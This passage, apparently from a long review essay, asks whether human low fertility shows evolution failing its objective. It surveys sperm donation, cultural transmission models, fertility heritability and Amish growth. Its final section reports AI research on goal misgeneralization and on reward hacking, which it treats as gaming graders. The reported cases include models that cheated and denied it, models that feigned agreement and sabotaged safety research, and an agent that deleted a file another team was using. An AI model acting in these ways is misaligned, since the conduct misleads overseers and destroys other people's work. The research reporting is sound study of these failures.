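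Hardly any men take up the offer. More than half of the sperm donors newly registered in Britain in 2020 came from abroad, mostly from Denmark and the United States. Not every man who wants to donate can. Nearly 12,000 men applied to Cryos, a large Danish sperm bank, at its Danish and American sites in 2018 and 2019, and fewer than 4% became donors. Some had health problems or sperm that froze badly, but more than half withdrew or stopped replying, which a man eager for descendants would not do.

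Legal caps can't explain men's reluctance to donate sperm. A limit of ten families stops a donor from having a hundred children, but it gives him no reason not to donate. Social penalties explain more, since a man may fear that his wife will object or that a child he has never met will contact him in eighteen years. But if he wanted only descendants, he would accept these risks in order to have fifteen children, even if donating ended a marriage that would have produced two. If he is put off by the thought of children he will never know, then he wants to be a father to his children, which donation doesn't offer.

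People who do donate seldom seem to be trying to increase their fitness either. In surveys they mostly mention helping people and being paid, although some like the idea of passing on their genes. Jonathan Meijer, a Dutchman who had fathered at least 550 children through clinics and private arrangements, told a court in The Hague that he wanted to help people who could not otherwise conceive. In 2023 the court banned him from donating to new parents, with a penalty of €100,000 for each violation. Pavel Durov, the founder of Telegram, says he has more than a hundred children in twelve countries and that a clinic told him donating was his civic duty. These two men have among the highest reproductive fitness of anyone alive, but neither gives that as his reason for donating.

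Sperm donation is a much better example of one man passing up offspring than of men in general doing so. Any one man could have far more children by donating, given how few other men do. But only about one British birth in 170 involves donated sperm or eggs. If every man in the country tried to donate, they would compete for the same few recipients, and the average man would gain about a hundredth of a child.

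### What changes when relatives count

Inclusive fitness can explain adopting a niece or grandchild, provided the adopter gives up little and the child would have done worse elsewhere. If only a person's own offspring counted, the adoption would look like wasted effort.

Adopting a stranger's child looks worse by inclusive fitness than by personal fitness. An infertile couple lose no offspring of their own by adopting, so their personal fitness doesn't fall. But as Eisenberg points out, they could have spent the same time and money on relatives. If that help would have let the woman's sister have two more children, adopting reduced the woman's inclusive fitness as much as losing a child of her own would have. The actual loss is probably much smaller, since help from childless relatives rarely seems to lead to extra births in rich countries.

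Considering inclusive fitness changes almost nothing about the case of a man who never donates sperm. Donating would barely reduce what he could do for his family, so he does not help them by abstaining.

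## Cultural transmission: models and field studies of small families

Adoptive parents can pass on their language, religion and idea of a proper family size to a child who has none of their genes. Teachers, friends and celebrities can do the same. When people learn from others besides their parents, a practice can become common even if those who follow it have fewer children.

Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman (1981) and Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1985) wrote founding texts in the mathematical study of cultural transmission, in which falling birth rates are a standard example. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* (Colleran 2016) reviews the models that followed. Vertical transmission, from parents to children, works much like genetic inheritance. Horizontal transmission runs between peers, and oblique transmission from older people other than parents, such as teachers.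 Horizontal and oblique transmission can spread a new idea much faster than vertical transmission, since one teacher, for example, can influence hundreds of pupils.

People also choose whom to copy, and they tend to choose those who are successful or respected, a tendency called prestige bias. Imitating a successful hunter takes less effort than learning to hunt by trial and error, but a learner can't always tell which of the hunter's habits made him successful, and may copy irrelevant ones too. Stulp and Barrett (2021) explain in *Do Data from Large Personal Networks Support Cultural Evolutionary Ideas about Kin and Fertility?* that prestige bias probably served fitness when the most respected people were heads of large families. Today many respected positions require long schooling and hard competition, which leave less time for children, and the people who win these positions are the ones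 others copy.

### How a small-family norm can spread

Suppose that couples with a small-family norm have two children, other couples have four, and husbands and wives share the same norm. Half of all young people adopt their parents' norm. The other half adopt the norm of a prominent adult, and people with the small-family norm are four times as likely as others to become prominent. If p is the share of adults with the small-family norm, its share in the next generation is

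½ × p/(2 − p) + ½ × 4p/(1 + 3p)

Here p/(2 − p) is the share of children born to small-family couples, and 4p/(1 + 3p) is the share of prominent adults who hold the small-family norm. The table starts with 1% of adults holding it.

| Generation | Share with the small-family norm | Average children per couple | Share if everyone copied their parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 4.0 | 1% |
| 5 | 27% | 3.5 | 0.03% |
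| 10 | 64% | 2.7 | Under 0.01% |
| 20 | 79% | 2.4 | Almost none |
| Long run | 83% | 2.3 | None |

Learning from people other than one's parents is not enough to produce this result. If prominent adults were a random sample of the population, the small-family norm would lose about a quarter of its share in each generation while it was rare. In this example, the norm can spread from rarity only if its followers are more than 1.5 times as likely as others to become prominent.

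Published models add education and conformity. In one by Ihara and Feldman, parents are slightly inclined to pass on a taste for schooling, and the small-family norm spreads faster because schooling exposes children to teachers. Kendal and colleagues found that such a norm can spread against strong natural selection if people learn a lot from their peers and feel little pressure to conform to the old norm. In a model by Borenstein and colleagues, contact between communities lets the norm reach places where education is still low. This fits the historical record, in which falls in fertility often spread between neighbours who shared a language or religion, even if some were much poorer.

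Colleran points out that these models usually assume that high-status people already have fewer children. The models are therefore better at explaining how small families spread than why they first appeared. Explaining why they appeared may require economic changes, such as the rising value of schooling.

The models also disagree about whether low fertility can last. Kolk and colleagues' model starts with 80% of people preferring small families. If children reliably inherit their parents' preferences, large families eventually take over. Small families persist only if new lifestyles associated with small families keep appearing and people adopt them despite their upbringing. Old Order Anabaptists such as the Amish, who keep apart from the surrounding society and have many children, are an example of what can happen where outside influence is weak.

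### Cultural fitness

An individual's cultural fitness for a trait is the number of people who acquire their version of the trait from that individual. If a learner has several sources, each gets a share of the credit. El Mouden, André and colleagues use the Price equation in *Cultural transmission and the evolution of human behaviour* (2014) to show that selection among cultural traits favours higher cultural fitness, which is distinct from genetic fitness.

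In the example above, suppose there are 1,000 adults at the start, ten of whom have the small-family norm. If we credit each parent with half of each child, these ten have one child each and everyone else has two. But about 44 young people learn the small-family norm from the ten, or 4.4 per adult, while the other adults pass on their norm to about 2.0 young people each. People with the small-family norm therefore have half the genetic fitness of the others but more than twice the cultural fitness. When 83% of adults have the small-family norm, both groups have the same cultural fitness, 1.17 learners each, but large-family people still have twice as many children.

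Traits that raise cultural fitness also raise genetic fitness if children learn only from their parents and learn accurately. This can also be true if people learn from others, provided those who attract the most learners have the most children. The two kinds of fitness conflict when people have to gain prominence during the same years they would otherwise spend having and raising children.

Cultural relatedness measures how much more likely than average two people are to share a norm. If soldiers who believe in a creed serve only with fellow believers, two soldiers in the same unit have a relatedness of 1 for the creed but perhaps zero for their genes. A sacrifice that fails Hamilton's rule when r is genetic relatedness can therefore still help the creed spread.

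El Mouden and colleagues expect genes and culture to evolve against each other when a norm lowers its followers' genetic fitness, because selection then favours genes that make people less susceptible to the norm.

The Price equation needs a second term for culture, because learners seldom copy exactly. Let z be the number of children a person considers ideal, w the number of people who learn from that person, and d how far those learners' ideal ends up, on average, from their teacher's. Then

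W Δz = Cov(w, z) + average of wd

where W is the average of w and Δz is the change in the average ideal. With fair genetic inheritance and no mutation, d averages out to zero. In culture it often doesn't. If every learner settled on an ideal 0.2 lower than their teacher's, the average would fall from four children to two in ten generations, even if people with small and large ideals attracted equally many learners.

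Daniel Nettle, a coauthor of El Mouden's 2014 paper, illustrates the problem with simulated songs in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020). The songs grow simpler over twenty generations in all three of his simulations. In the first, learners prefer singers with simple songs. In the second, they choose singers at random but forget the difficult passages. In the third, they prefer virtuosos with complex songs but forget so much that the songs get simpler anyway. The three curves of song complexity look almost identical. Similarly, a long fall in family size doesn't prove cultural selection for small families, because each generation might have revised what it learned to suit its own wishes.

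### Fewer relatives, less encouragement

Prestige may not be the only bias involved. Newson, Postmes and colleagues (2006), in *Influences on Communication about Reproduction*, tested part of the kin-influence hypothesis, which holds that people get slightly more encouragement to have children from relatives than from friends and colleagues. Under Hamilton's rule, relatives have a genetic stake in one another's children. When people move away for school and work, they talk less with relatives, and each generation hears a little less encouragement than the last.

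In their model, young people take a share A of their norms from parents and the rest from non-relatives. Parents who favour small families sometimes teach their children to want large ones, and non-relatives who favour large families sometimes teach young people to want small ones. If each happens 10% of the time and people with the large-family norm have 3% more children, that norm settles at 92% of the population when A is 90% and at 37% when A is 30%.

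The large drop depends on the small difference in births. If large-family people had twice as many children, as in the earlier example, their norm would stay at 93% even with parents supplying only three tenths. That figure overstates the norm's resilience, because the model also gives people with more children more influence over other people's children. Without that assumption, the figure is 66%. Newson and colleagues have in mind a gradual erosion of norms. Each step might reduce births only slightly, but it would take many steps to get from families of six to families of two.

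In one experiment, 379 women, mostly British, each read a story in which a younger woman asks an older one, either her mother or a friend, whether to have a baby. Each participant wrote the older woman's reply, then gave her own opinion. When the younger woman's husband was dying and she would have to raise the child alone, participants who had played the mother had about 0.3 times the odds of personally favouring pregnancy as those who had played the friend. When her situation was easy, they had about twice the odds, though this difference was not statistically significant. The written advice did not differ reliably between the two roles, which is a weakness because norms spread through what people tell each other rather than through private opinions.

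Surveys of people's social circles give mixed support. In *Does the kin orientation of a British woman's social network influence her entry into motherhood?*, Mathews and Sear (2013) found that childless women with more relatives among their three closest contacts outside the household were more likely to have a first baby, at every age. But women who want children may also stay closer to their families, which could explain the association.

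Stulp and Barrett asked 706 Dutch women about 25 contacts each. The women felt slightly more pressure to have children from their parents than from non-relatives. However, they said they could talk about having children with 41% of their friends and only about a quarter of their blood relatives. They could ask more than half of those relatives for help with childcare, compared with 37% of friends. That fits Paul Turke's older proposal that couples have fewer children because they expect less help with raising them. In his account, couples respond to a real increase in the work they must do themselves, whether or not norms have changed.

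### Villages in southern Poland

The best direct comparison of cultural and economic explanations comes from a farming region in southern Poland. Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues (2014), in *Community-level education accelerates the cultural evolution of fertility decline*, interviewed 1,995 women in 21 villages and a town. The communities had the same religion and similar economies, but women over 45 averaged 3.0 children in one community and 4.75 in another.

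Women whose education was one standard deviation above their community's average had 13% fewer children than women at the average. Where the community's average was one standard deviation higher, women had 18% fewer children, after adjustment for wealth, farming, population density and other factors. Comparing women whose education was equally far from their community's average, the statistical model predicted 3.25 children in the least educated community and 1.64 in the most educated.

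Colleran and colleagues found that less educated women had fewer children, and better educated friends, where more of their neighbours had been to university. Family sizes became more alike in educated communities even when the women's schooling did not. The researchers found no sign that highly educated women responded most to having educated neighbours, which would be expected if parents in educated places were having fewer children to compete through schooling.

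This is good evidence that neighbours matter, but it doesn't show how. A woman who sees that educated couples with two children live well might copy them out of respect, or conclude that a small family would help her live well too. Colleran notes more generally that these two explanations often predict the same behaviour. Communities with more educated women may also differ in ways the researchers didn't measure, such as school quality, and 22 communities is a small sample for separating such influences.

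In these villages, *Fertility decline and the changing dynamics of wealth, status and inequality* (Colleran, Jasienska and colleagues, 2015) found that wealth and status generally had opposite effects on fertility, and that both effects varied between communities.

The Polish results give the kin-influence hypothesis only partial support. The 2014 study found no link between a community's education and the share of relatives among women's close contacts, so fewer relatives can't explain the effect of educated neighbours. Colleran (2020), in *Market integration reduces kin density in women's ego-networks in rural Poland*, looked instead at how far households depended on wages rather than farming. Where a community's dependence on wages was one standard deviation higher, the odds of kinship ties within a woman's circle were 13% lower, though the circle was no smaller. This is the social change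 the hypothesis requires, but the study did not test whether women with fewer such ties went on to have fewer children.

### Competition between cultures

Norms can also spread because the groups that hold them outcompete other groups, a process called cultural group selection. Conformity keeps the members of each group alike and the groups distinct, and a successful group's norms spread through conquest, migration or imitation. Colleran's review describes low fertility under this theory as bad for the individual but good for the group. A society that raises few children and educates them well may grow rich, attract immigrants and be copied by other societies.

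Micheletti (2020), in *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness to integrate social transmission*, warns against confusing two processes that are usually both called cultural selection. A cultural trait can spread because its holders have more surviving children, or because more people copy it. In today's rich countries, the small-family norm can spread only by being copied. A society with 1.4 children per woman replaces about two thirds of each generation, so it needs newcomers from societies with more births to keep its numbers steady. If those societies adopt the same norm, it loses its source of newcomers.

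In *Cultural inheritance is driving a major transition in human evolution* (*BioScience*, 2025), Waring and Wood make the much larger claim that culture is replacing genes as the main way people inherit useful traits, and that this is also making groups, rather than individuals, the main units of selection. "Human evolution seems to be changing gears," Waring said in the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*.

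Part of their case is speed. They adapt an equation from animal breeding,

ΔZ = h²S/G

where ΔZ is the change in a trait per unit of time, h² is how faithfully learners or offspring inherit it, S is the strength of selection and G is the time between acquiring the trait and passing it on. If h² and S are equal, a habit that people pass on after five years changes five times as fast as a gene they pass on after twenty-five. Caesarean sections, for instance, have solved a problem of childbirth before genetic selection could.

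Waring and Wood propose two measures of how far the transition has gone: the share of inherited influence on people's traits that is cultural, and the share of variation in individual fitness that lies between groups. Both would approach 1 if the transition were complete. They don't calculate either for humans, so their conclusion about the present rests on their interpretation of examples. They also concede that genes still play "an overwhelmingly large role" in shaping human traits and that the transition is far from complete.

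They also predict that selection against people who don't reproduce will weaken over the long run, as group-controlled skills come to matter more than numbers. They compare this to the evolution of bodies, in which most cells stopped founding new organisms. But a skin cell has the same genes as the egg or sperm cells it supports, so it helps pass on its own genes without founding a new organism. A childless person shares a culture with the next generation but, apart from relatives, no more genes than chance would predict.

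### Counting culture as part of evolution's objective

Someone who thinks humans are aligned with evolution could reply that evolution now works through culture as well as genes. By that standard, a childless teacher with hundreds of devoted pupils is very successful.

Like van Hateren's broader fitness, this reply replaces the genetic quantity in Hamilton's rule with a different one. Inclusive fitness extends personal fitness but still counts shared genes, whereas the teacher's success is the success of a norm.

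A person's cultural success has no single measure. A teacher may pass on her preference for small families to dozens of pupils and her religion to none. Whether she counts as successful depends on which trait we measure, and anyone who chooses the trait afterwards can pick one that spread.

The elasticity objection is that no outcome could count as failing an objective stretched in this way. The Price equation describes any change in any population, so something has always increased its share. If births rise, genes for wanting children may have done well, and if births fall, the small-family norm has. Even if humanity died out, the books left in its libraries would count as a success because they had outlasted people. Grace's proposal that evolution favours whatever tends to exist has the same defect.

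The objection does not apply to a cultural objective that someone specifies in advance. The Shakers, a celibate Christian sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the mid-nineteenth century, nearly all of them converts or children the sect had taken in. Only a handful remain, so their rule of celibacy failed by the standard of cultural fitness as well as genetic fitness. The small-family norm has done far better culturally so far, but its success doesn't make up for the descendants its followers might have had.

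A more plausible reading is that cultural selection has partly displaced genetic selection. Genetic selection produced people who copy the successful, because doing so used to raise fitness. Who gets copied now depends less on who has children, so the same tendency no longer leads to higher fitness. On this reading, people really have departed from evolution's genetic objective, partly because of culture.

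It is less certain that culture counts as a second optimiser. Nettle argues that culture is a system of inheritance only metaphorically, since learners rebuild what they observe for their own purposes. If couples mostly choose two children because they have worked out what suits them, their own desires explain the small families, and no rival process needs to have selected for anything. The Polish study can't distinguish these possibilities because it recorded who women's friends were, but not where each woman got her idea of the right family size.

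People's motives don't match an evolutionary objective on either reading. A woman who has two children because the people she admires have two is not trying to maximise the number of people who copy her or to spread her genes.

Culture makes small families a less exact parallel to goal misgeneralization. In the usual comparison, an agent keeps the goals it acquired in training but meets new conditions. In the cultural models, two women with the same inborn drives may have four children or two depending on whom they learned from, and the gap between behaviour and fitness can widen over many generations of learners. Testing a single person's drives would not reveal how wide that gap would eventually become in the population.

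## Genetic and family data on whether selection is raising fertility again

A small-family norm can spread by learning, but people with large families still produce more than their share of the next generation. If their children inherit some of what led them to have large families, average fertility should eventually rise. On this view, low fertility is a short lag that arose because conditions changed faster than genes could, and people who want many children even in the new conditions will eventually make up the population.

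Collins and Richards (2012) proposed in *Evolution, Fertility and the Ageing Population* that a recent rise in fertility in developed countries was the start of a broad return to above-replacement levels. The rise didn't last, and the US rate is now at a record low. That counts against their timing but not necessarily against the idea that selection is raising fertility, since the speed of selection depends on how heritable family size is and how much it varies.

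### How heritable is family size?

The heritability of a trait, written h², is the share of its variation in a population that is due to genetic differences between people. A heritability of 0.3 for number of children means that genetic differences account for 30% of the variation in that number across the population, not that genes are responsible for 30% of any one person's children.

Biologists expect traits closely tied to fitness to have low heritability, as *Unveiling recent and ongoing adaptive selection in human populations* (2024) notes. Variants that raise fertility spread until nearly everyone has them, which leaves little variation. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, explain why heritability can rise again when conditions change. For instance, a strong wish for children may affect family size much more where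 couples choose how many to have than where almost everyone has a large family. Among Danish twins, the heritability of women's fertility was close to zero before birth rates fell and reached 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall.

Most estimates of the heritability of fertility in modern populations are between 0.2 and 0.4, and many come from twins. If identical twins have more similar family sizes than fraternal twins, researchers attribute the difference to genes. But twins also influence each other. In *Heritability and social interaction in labor market outcomes*, Card, Rothstein and Yi (2026) found that the part of earnings that depends on the employer looked much less heritable once they excluded twins who worked at the same firm. Estimates for fertility could also be too high if identical twins copy each other's decisions about children more than fraternal twins do.

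*Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies* (Tropf, Stulp and colleagues, 2015) avoided this problem by comparing unrelated women. It tested whether women who shared slightly more of their common genetic variants also had more similar numbers of children. Among 4,865 British and Dutch women aged 45 or over, common variants accounted for 10% of the variation in number of children, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The method misses rare variants, so the full heritability is probably higher.

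### How fast could fertility rise?

The breeder's equation, which Waring and Wood adapted to culture, is

R = h²S

R is the change in a trait's average over one generation. S, the selection differential, is the difference between the average among parents, counting each parent once per child, and the average in the whole population. Here the trait is the number of children, w, which is also the measure of fitness. The covariance in the Price equation therefore becomes a variance, and

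S = Var(w) / W

Suppose three women have zero, two and four children respectively. They average two, but their six children come from families that average 3.33, so S is 1.33. If h² is 0.3, the next generation should average 0.4 more children, or 2.4.

Collins and Page assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern expected if births occurred at random. The variance of a Poisson distribution equals its average, so S is always 1. Real family sizes often vary less. The British women in Tropf's sample averaged 2.07 children with a standard deviation of 1.21, so S was 0.71. The table shows the results if generations last 30 years and nothing else changes.

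| Heritability | Variation in family size | Rise per generation | Time to go from 1.6 to 2.1 children | Time to go from 0.9 to 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Poisson | 0.30 | 50 years | 120 years |
| 0.3 | As among the British women | 0.21 | 70 years | 170 years |
| 0.1 | As among the British women | 0.07 | 210 years | 510 years |

A country with the US fertility rate would therefore need between two and seven generations to return to replacement, and one with South Korea's rate would need between four and seventeen. But fertility also changes for other reasons. Singapore's rate fell by 0.37 in the ten years to 2025, more than selection would restore in thirty years even on the most favourable assumptions.

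### Selection in genetic data

Geneticists can look for selection directly with polygenic scores. A polygenic score adds up a person's variants at many places in the genome, weighting each by how strongly earlier studies linked it to a trait such as years of schooling. If people with high scores have fewer children, the average score should fall, and the Price equation gives the expected size of the fall.

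*Genetic evidence for natural selection in humans in the contemporary United States* (Beauchamp, 2016) used data from a large national survey on people of European ancestry born between 1931 and 1953. Beauchamp estimated that selection was reducing the genetic tendency towards schooling by the equivalent of about six weeks of education per generation. Actual schooling increased over the same period, by far more than this estimated reduction.

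Kong, Frigge and colleagues (2017), in *Selection against variants in the genome associated with educational attainment*, studied a much larger sample, 109,120 Icelanders born between 1910 and 1975. Women whose genetic score for education was one standard deviation higher had 0.084 fewer children, compared with an average of 2.84 for women, and men with a score that much higher had 0.054 fewer. The average score fell by about 0.010 standard deviations per decade, or one standard deviation per thousand years. The score captures only part of the genetic component of education, and Kong and colleagues think the full component could be falling two to three times as fast.

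Nearly all of this association came from early births. When Kong and colleagues excluded children born to mothers aged 21 or younger, women's scores were no longer related to how many children they had. Adjusting for the schooling people actually received did not remove the association, so education itself explains only part of it.

Larger and later datasets show the same pattern. *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans* (Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui, 2022) calculated 33 scores for 409,629 British people and found that scores predicting more education, higher earnings and better health generally went with fewer children. *Natural Selection Across Three Generations of Americans* (Hugh-Jones and Edwards, 2024) found similar selection among 8,827 white Americans, and data on their siblings and grandchildren suggested selection in the same direction. After correcting for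 errors in the scores, the paper estimated changes mostly below 0.2 standard deviations per generation, with wide margins of error.

These associations partly reflect social conditions. In Britain they were several times as large in the poorest households as in the richest, and they reversed among women who had their first child at 22 or later. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui attribute this partly to the income that parents give up, which Kaplan also used to explain small families. Higher earners give up more but can also afford more children, and the first effect is stronger than the second among poorer people. The American data only partly supported this explanation, because the associations were larger among people with low incomes but not among those with little schooling.

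The direction of selection can also change with conditions. *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia* (2026) finds that variants now associated with longer schooling became more common over the long run, whereas they became less common in Iceland in the last century. Nobody went to school for most of that longer period, so the variants must have spread because of other effects.

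The genetic data also indicate that help to relatives does not, on average, make up for small families, at least in the populations of European descent that these studies cover. Relatives often carry the same variants, so the covariance already includes any extra births that this help causes. Selection is acting against the variants that raise education scores, which would not be happening if people with high scores had made up for having fewer children by helping relatives.

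The effects are too small to determine what people do. Tropf and colleagues found that genetic variants linked to a later first birth were also linked to having fewer children, so selection should favour earlier motherhood. Yet the average age at first birth has risen by four or five years in nearly all European countries since the 1970s. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* (2025) also concludes that cultural and economic influences can override selection.

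### Two forecasts

Collins and Page added the heritability of fertility to the United Nations' population model. The UN assumed that fertility in countries with low birth rates would settle around a long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, using a heritability of 0.3. This raised the projected world fertility rate at the end of the century from 1.82 to 2.21, and the projected population from 11.3 billion to 12.4 billion.

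The calculation for Europe is nearly the same as in the first row of the table. A rise of 0.3 per generation is 0.05 every five years, or 0.85 between 2010–15 and 2095–2100. That takes Europe from about 1.6 children per woman to the 2.46 that Collins and Page project. By the same reasoning, the US rate should have risen by about 0.1 since 2015, but it has fallen by more than 0.2. Collins and Page allow that new lifestyles or technologies could delay the recovery, but they assume none in the forecast.

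Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that high fertility can pass from mother to daughter without ever restoring growth. In their simplest model, daughters of low-fertility women always have low fertility themselves. The high-fertility group then grows only if

retention × daughters per woman > 1

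where retention is the share of daughters who keep their mothers' high fertility. If high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and 80% of those daughters follow them, the product is 0.96 and the group shrinks.

Arenberg and colleagues also give an example in which daughters can move between a high-fertility and a low-fertility group in either direction. Women in the high-fertility group have 1.2 daughters on average, and women in the low-fertility group have 0.33, a quarter of whom join the high-fertility group. In the long run, about three quarters of women belong to the high-fertility group, but the population still shrinks by about 1.3% per generation. A researcher studying this population would find that women from large families tend to have large families, and might wrongly predict growth.

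The two models differ in what happens to the children of large families. In Collins and Page's model, these children are closer to the average than their parents were, but the average rises with each generation. In Arenberg's example, a fixed share of them returns to low fertility each generation, so the gains are gradually lost. Genes fit Collins and Page's model better, because a woman who inherits a variant can pass it on even if she has only one child, while norms learned from people other than parents fit Arenberg's better.

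It is unclear how much of the family resemblance is genetic. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* (2025) describes a Swedish study of people who had an extra sibling because their mother gave birth to twins. They did not have more children as a result, so growing up in a large family can't be the whole explanation. Shared genes could explain the resemblance, but so could religion or class. Vogl, in *Intergenerational Associations and the Fertility Transition*, used data from 40 developing countries and found that the resemblance breaks down when fertility starts to fall and later grows stronger.

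Even perfect retention is not enough to sustain a high-fertility group if its birth rate falls below replacement. Arenberg and colleagues examined 48 mostly developing countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births, and found falling fertility in all but two. Religious American women born in the 1970s had about 20% fewer children than those born in the 1940s, a decline as large as that among other American women.

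A newer model supports Collins and Page's conclusion through a different mechanism. Marginal Revolution's *The fertility asymptote?* (2026) quotes a paper by Sebastian Galiani and Raul Sosa in which parents work to pass on their culture to their children. In their simulations, groups that have many children and keep most of them in the group become a larger share of the population, until the total population grows. This satisfies Arenberg's condition, so the disagreement is largely about whether such groups exist and will last.

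### The Amish

At least one such group exists. Amish women in the United States have about six children on average, and about 85% of young people join the church as adults. If three of the six children are daughters, about 2.55 of them stay, far above the replacement level of 1. A group that multiplies by 2.55 about every 27 years doubles in about 20, which is consistent with the growth of the Amish population from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 400,000 in 2024.

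The Amish could lose much of this advantage and still grow. At six children per woman, their numbers would shrink only if retention fell below a third. At 85% retention, they would shrink only if fertility fell below about 2.4 children per woman. If they kept doubling every 20 years, they would equal today's US population in about two centuries.

The Amish may not be able to sustain their growth. Their way of life depends on a much larger society that buys their goods, provides hospitals and leaves them alone, and scarce land has already pushed many of them out of farming. Overcoming Bias' *How Long Will Population Fall?* also points out, as a reason for suspicion, that selection of this kind did not halt the long decline of ancient empires such as Rome. That comparison is hard to assess because nobody knows how heritable fertility was in Rome.

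The Amish case is better evidence about culture than about genes, because people who leave the community usually have smaller families than those who stay, even though both groups have the same ancestors.

### A correction by replacement

If fertility does recover, humans will have done better by evolution's standard than today's birth rates suggest. A lag of two to seventeen generations is short for a species about 300,000 years old, and judging humans by 2026 alone would mean mistaking a temporary dip for a lasting failure. This possibility weakens the strong claim to the extent that the claim rests on present family sizes.

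But selection works by gradually replacing the descendants of people who have few children with those of people who have more, not by correcting anyone's goals. People who have larger families need not want fitness either. Amish parents have large families because they regard children as a gift from God, and the genetic variants now spreading in Iceland and Britain are associated with early births and less schooling. Selection would be exchanging one set of proxies for another that works better in present conditions but could fail when conditions change again.

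Replacement also takes time, and the people with the "wrong" goals are in charge until it happens. They could edit their children's genes or hand their work to machines long before selection restored the birth rate. Similarly, if an AI system took an irreversible action soon after its goals diverged from its training, there would be no later generations in which to correct it. A recovery over centuries therefore offers little reassurance about such a system, unless its developers can correct it much faster than selection corrects people.

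## Experiments on AI systems: which goals training produces

AI researchers can train the same system many times and change one condition at a time, which nobody can do with human evolution. They also know the objective exactly, because they wrote it. They can judge how well an agent did by its score, without having to decide whether births among relatives count.

### The coin at the end of the level

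The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever led to reward. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else. In the training levels, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall.

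Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places. The agent still got past the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right, apparently because that was easier.

Counting coins is a poor way to detect this, because a coin often lies in the agent's path. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, reports that an agent trained this way got the displaced coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The difference may come from greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

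In an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, a single training run produced two different proxies in one agent. When they made the level's end wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, so it wasn't seeking the wall either. But a second part of the agent, which estimated how much reward was still to come, gave its highest estimates when the character stood at the wall. A visible coin made no significant difference to those estimates.

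It can be hard to guess which proxy an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89% of the time.

When just 2% of the training levels had coins in random places, the agent pursued the coin much more reliably, and more randomisation helped further. It was harder to correct a maze agent that had learned to head for the top right corner, where the cheese always was. In further runs with the cheese placed anywhere in a region around that corner, agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large. A proxy can therefore survive training in which it sometimes fails, just as the desire for sex survived among ancestors for whom most sex produced no child.

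One experiment closely resembles Kaplan's account of why rich parents have small families. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for opening chests, each of which took one key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were now useless. In Kaplan's account, people likewise keep gathering wealth and education after these no longer limit how many grandchildren they can have.

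*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that causes its own distribution shift, as humans did. The agent gains a point for each apple it collects and loses one whenever a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, which destroy any monster that runs into them. Monsters are nearly always present in 25-step rounds, so an agent trained on such rounds learns to collect shields. In 200-step rounds, this agent often destroys all the monsters and then keeps collecting shields it doesn't need, so it collects fewer apples. Agents trained on 100-step rounds had met stretches without monsters, and they switched to apples once the monsters were gone.

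In these cases, the agents remain skilful but fail at the intended task. The failures provide less evidence about motive, because Shah and colleagues define a system's goal by what its behaviour achieves and do not require the system to represent or desire anything. They are still clear cases of goal misgeneralization, so humans are not, as Yudkowsky suggested, the only known example of a selection process missing its objective.

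### Rewards that pay for the wrong thing

In all these games, the reward was correct and the agent learned the wrong goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes this from goal misspecification, in which the reward fails to capture what the developers want, and notes that both can happen in the same system. Langosco and colleagues explain that the two can be told apart by how the system scores on its training reward. A system trained on a flawed reward can misbehave and still score well, whereas a system with a misgeneralized goal scores badly.

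Much recent research on language models concerns reward hacking, in which a system exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store and deleted a large file another team was still using. A score that measured only free space would count this as a success.

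Reward hacking is therefore not in itself evidence for the evolution argument, since the system achieves what its training rewarded. Concluding that training failed to instil the rewarded objective because the system didn't do the intended task would be like concluding that selection failed because a worker ant has few or no offspring.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. In December 2026 the safety company Gray Swan published results from repeated runs of 25 scenarios. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Given a gap this wide, cheating is unlikely to be an inevitable result of training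 by reward. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that this newer Google model only rarely tried to game its grading during training.

Learning to cheat can also change how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied a model that had learned reward hacks in coding environments. It went on to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as feigning agreement with its developers' aims and sabotaging safety research. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, who discuss this work, suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. (A grader is the automated process that scores a model's outputs.)

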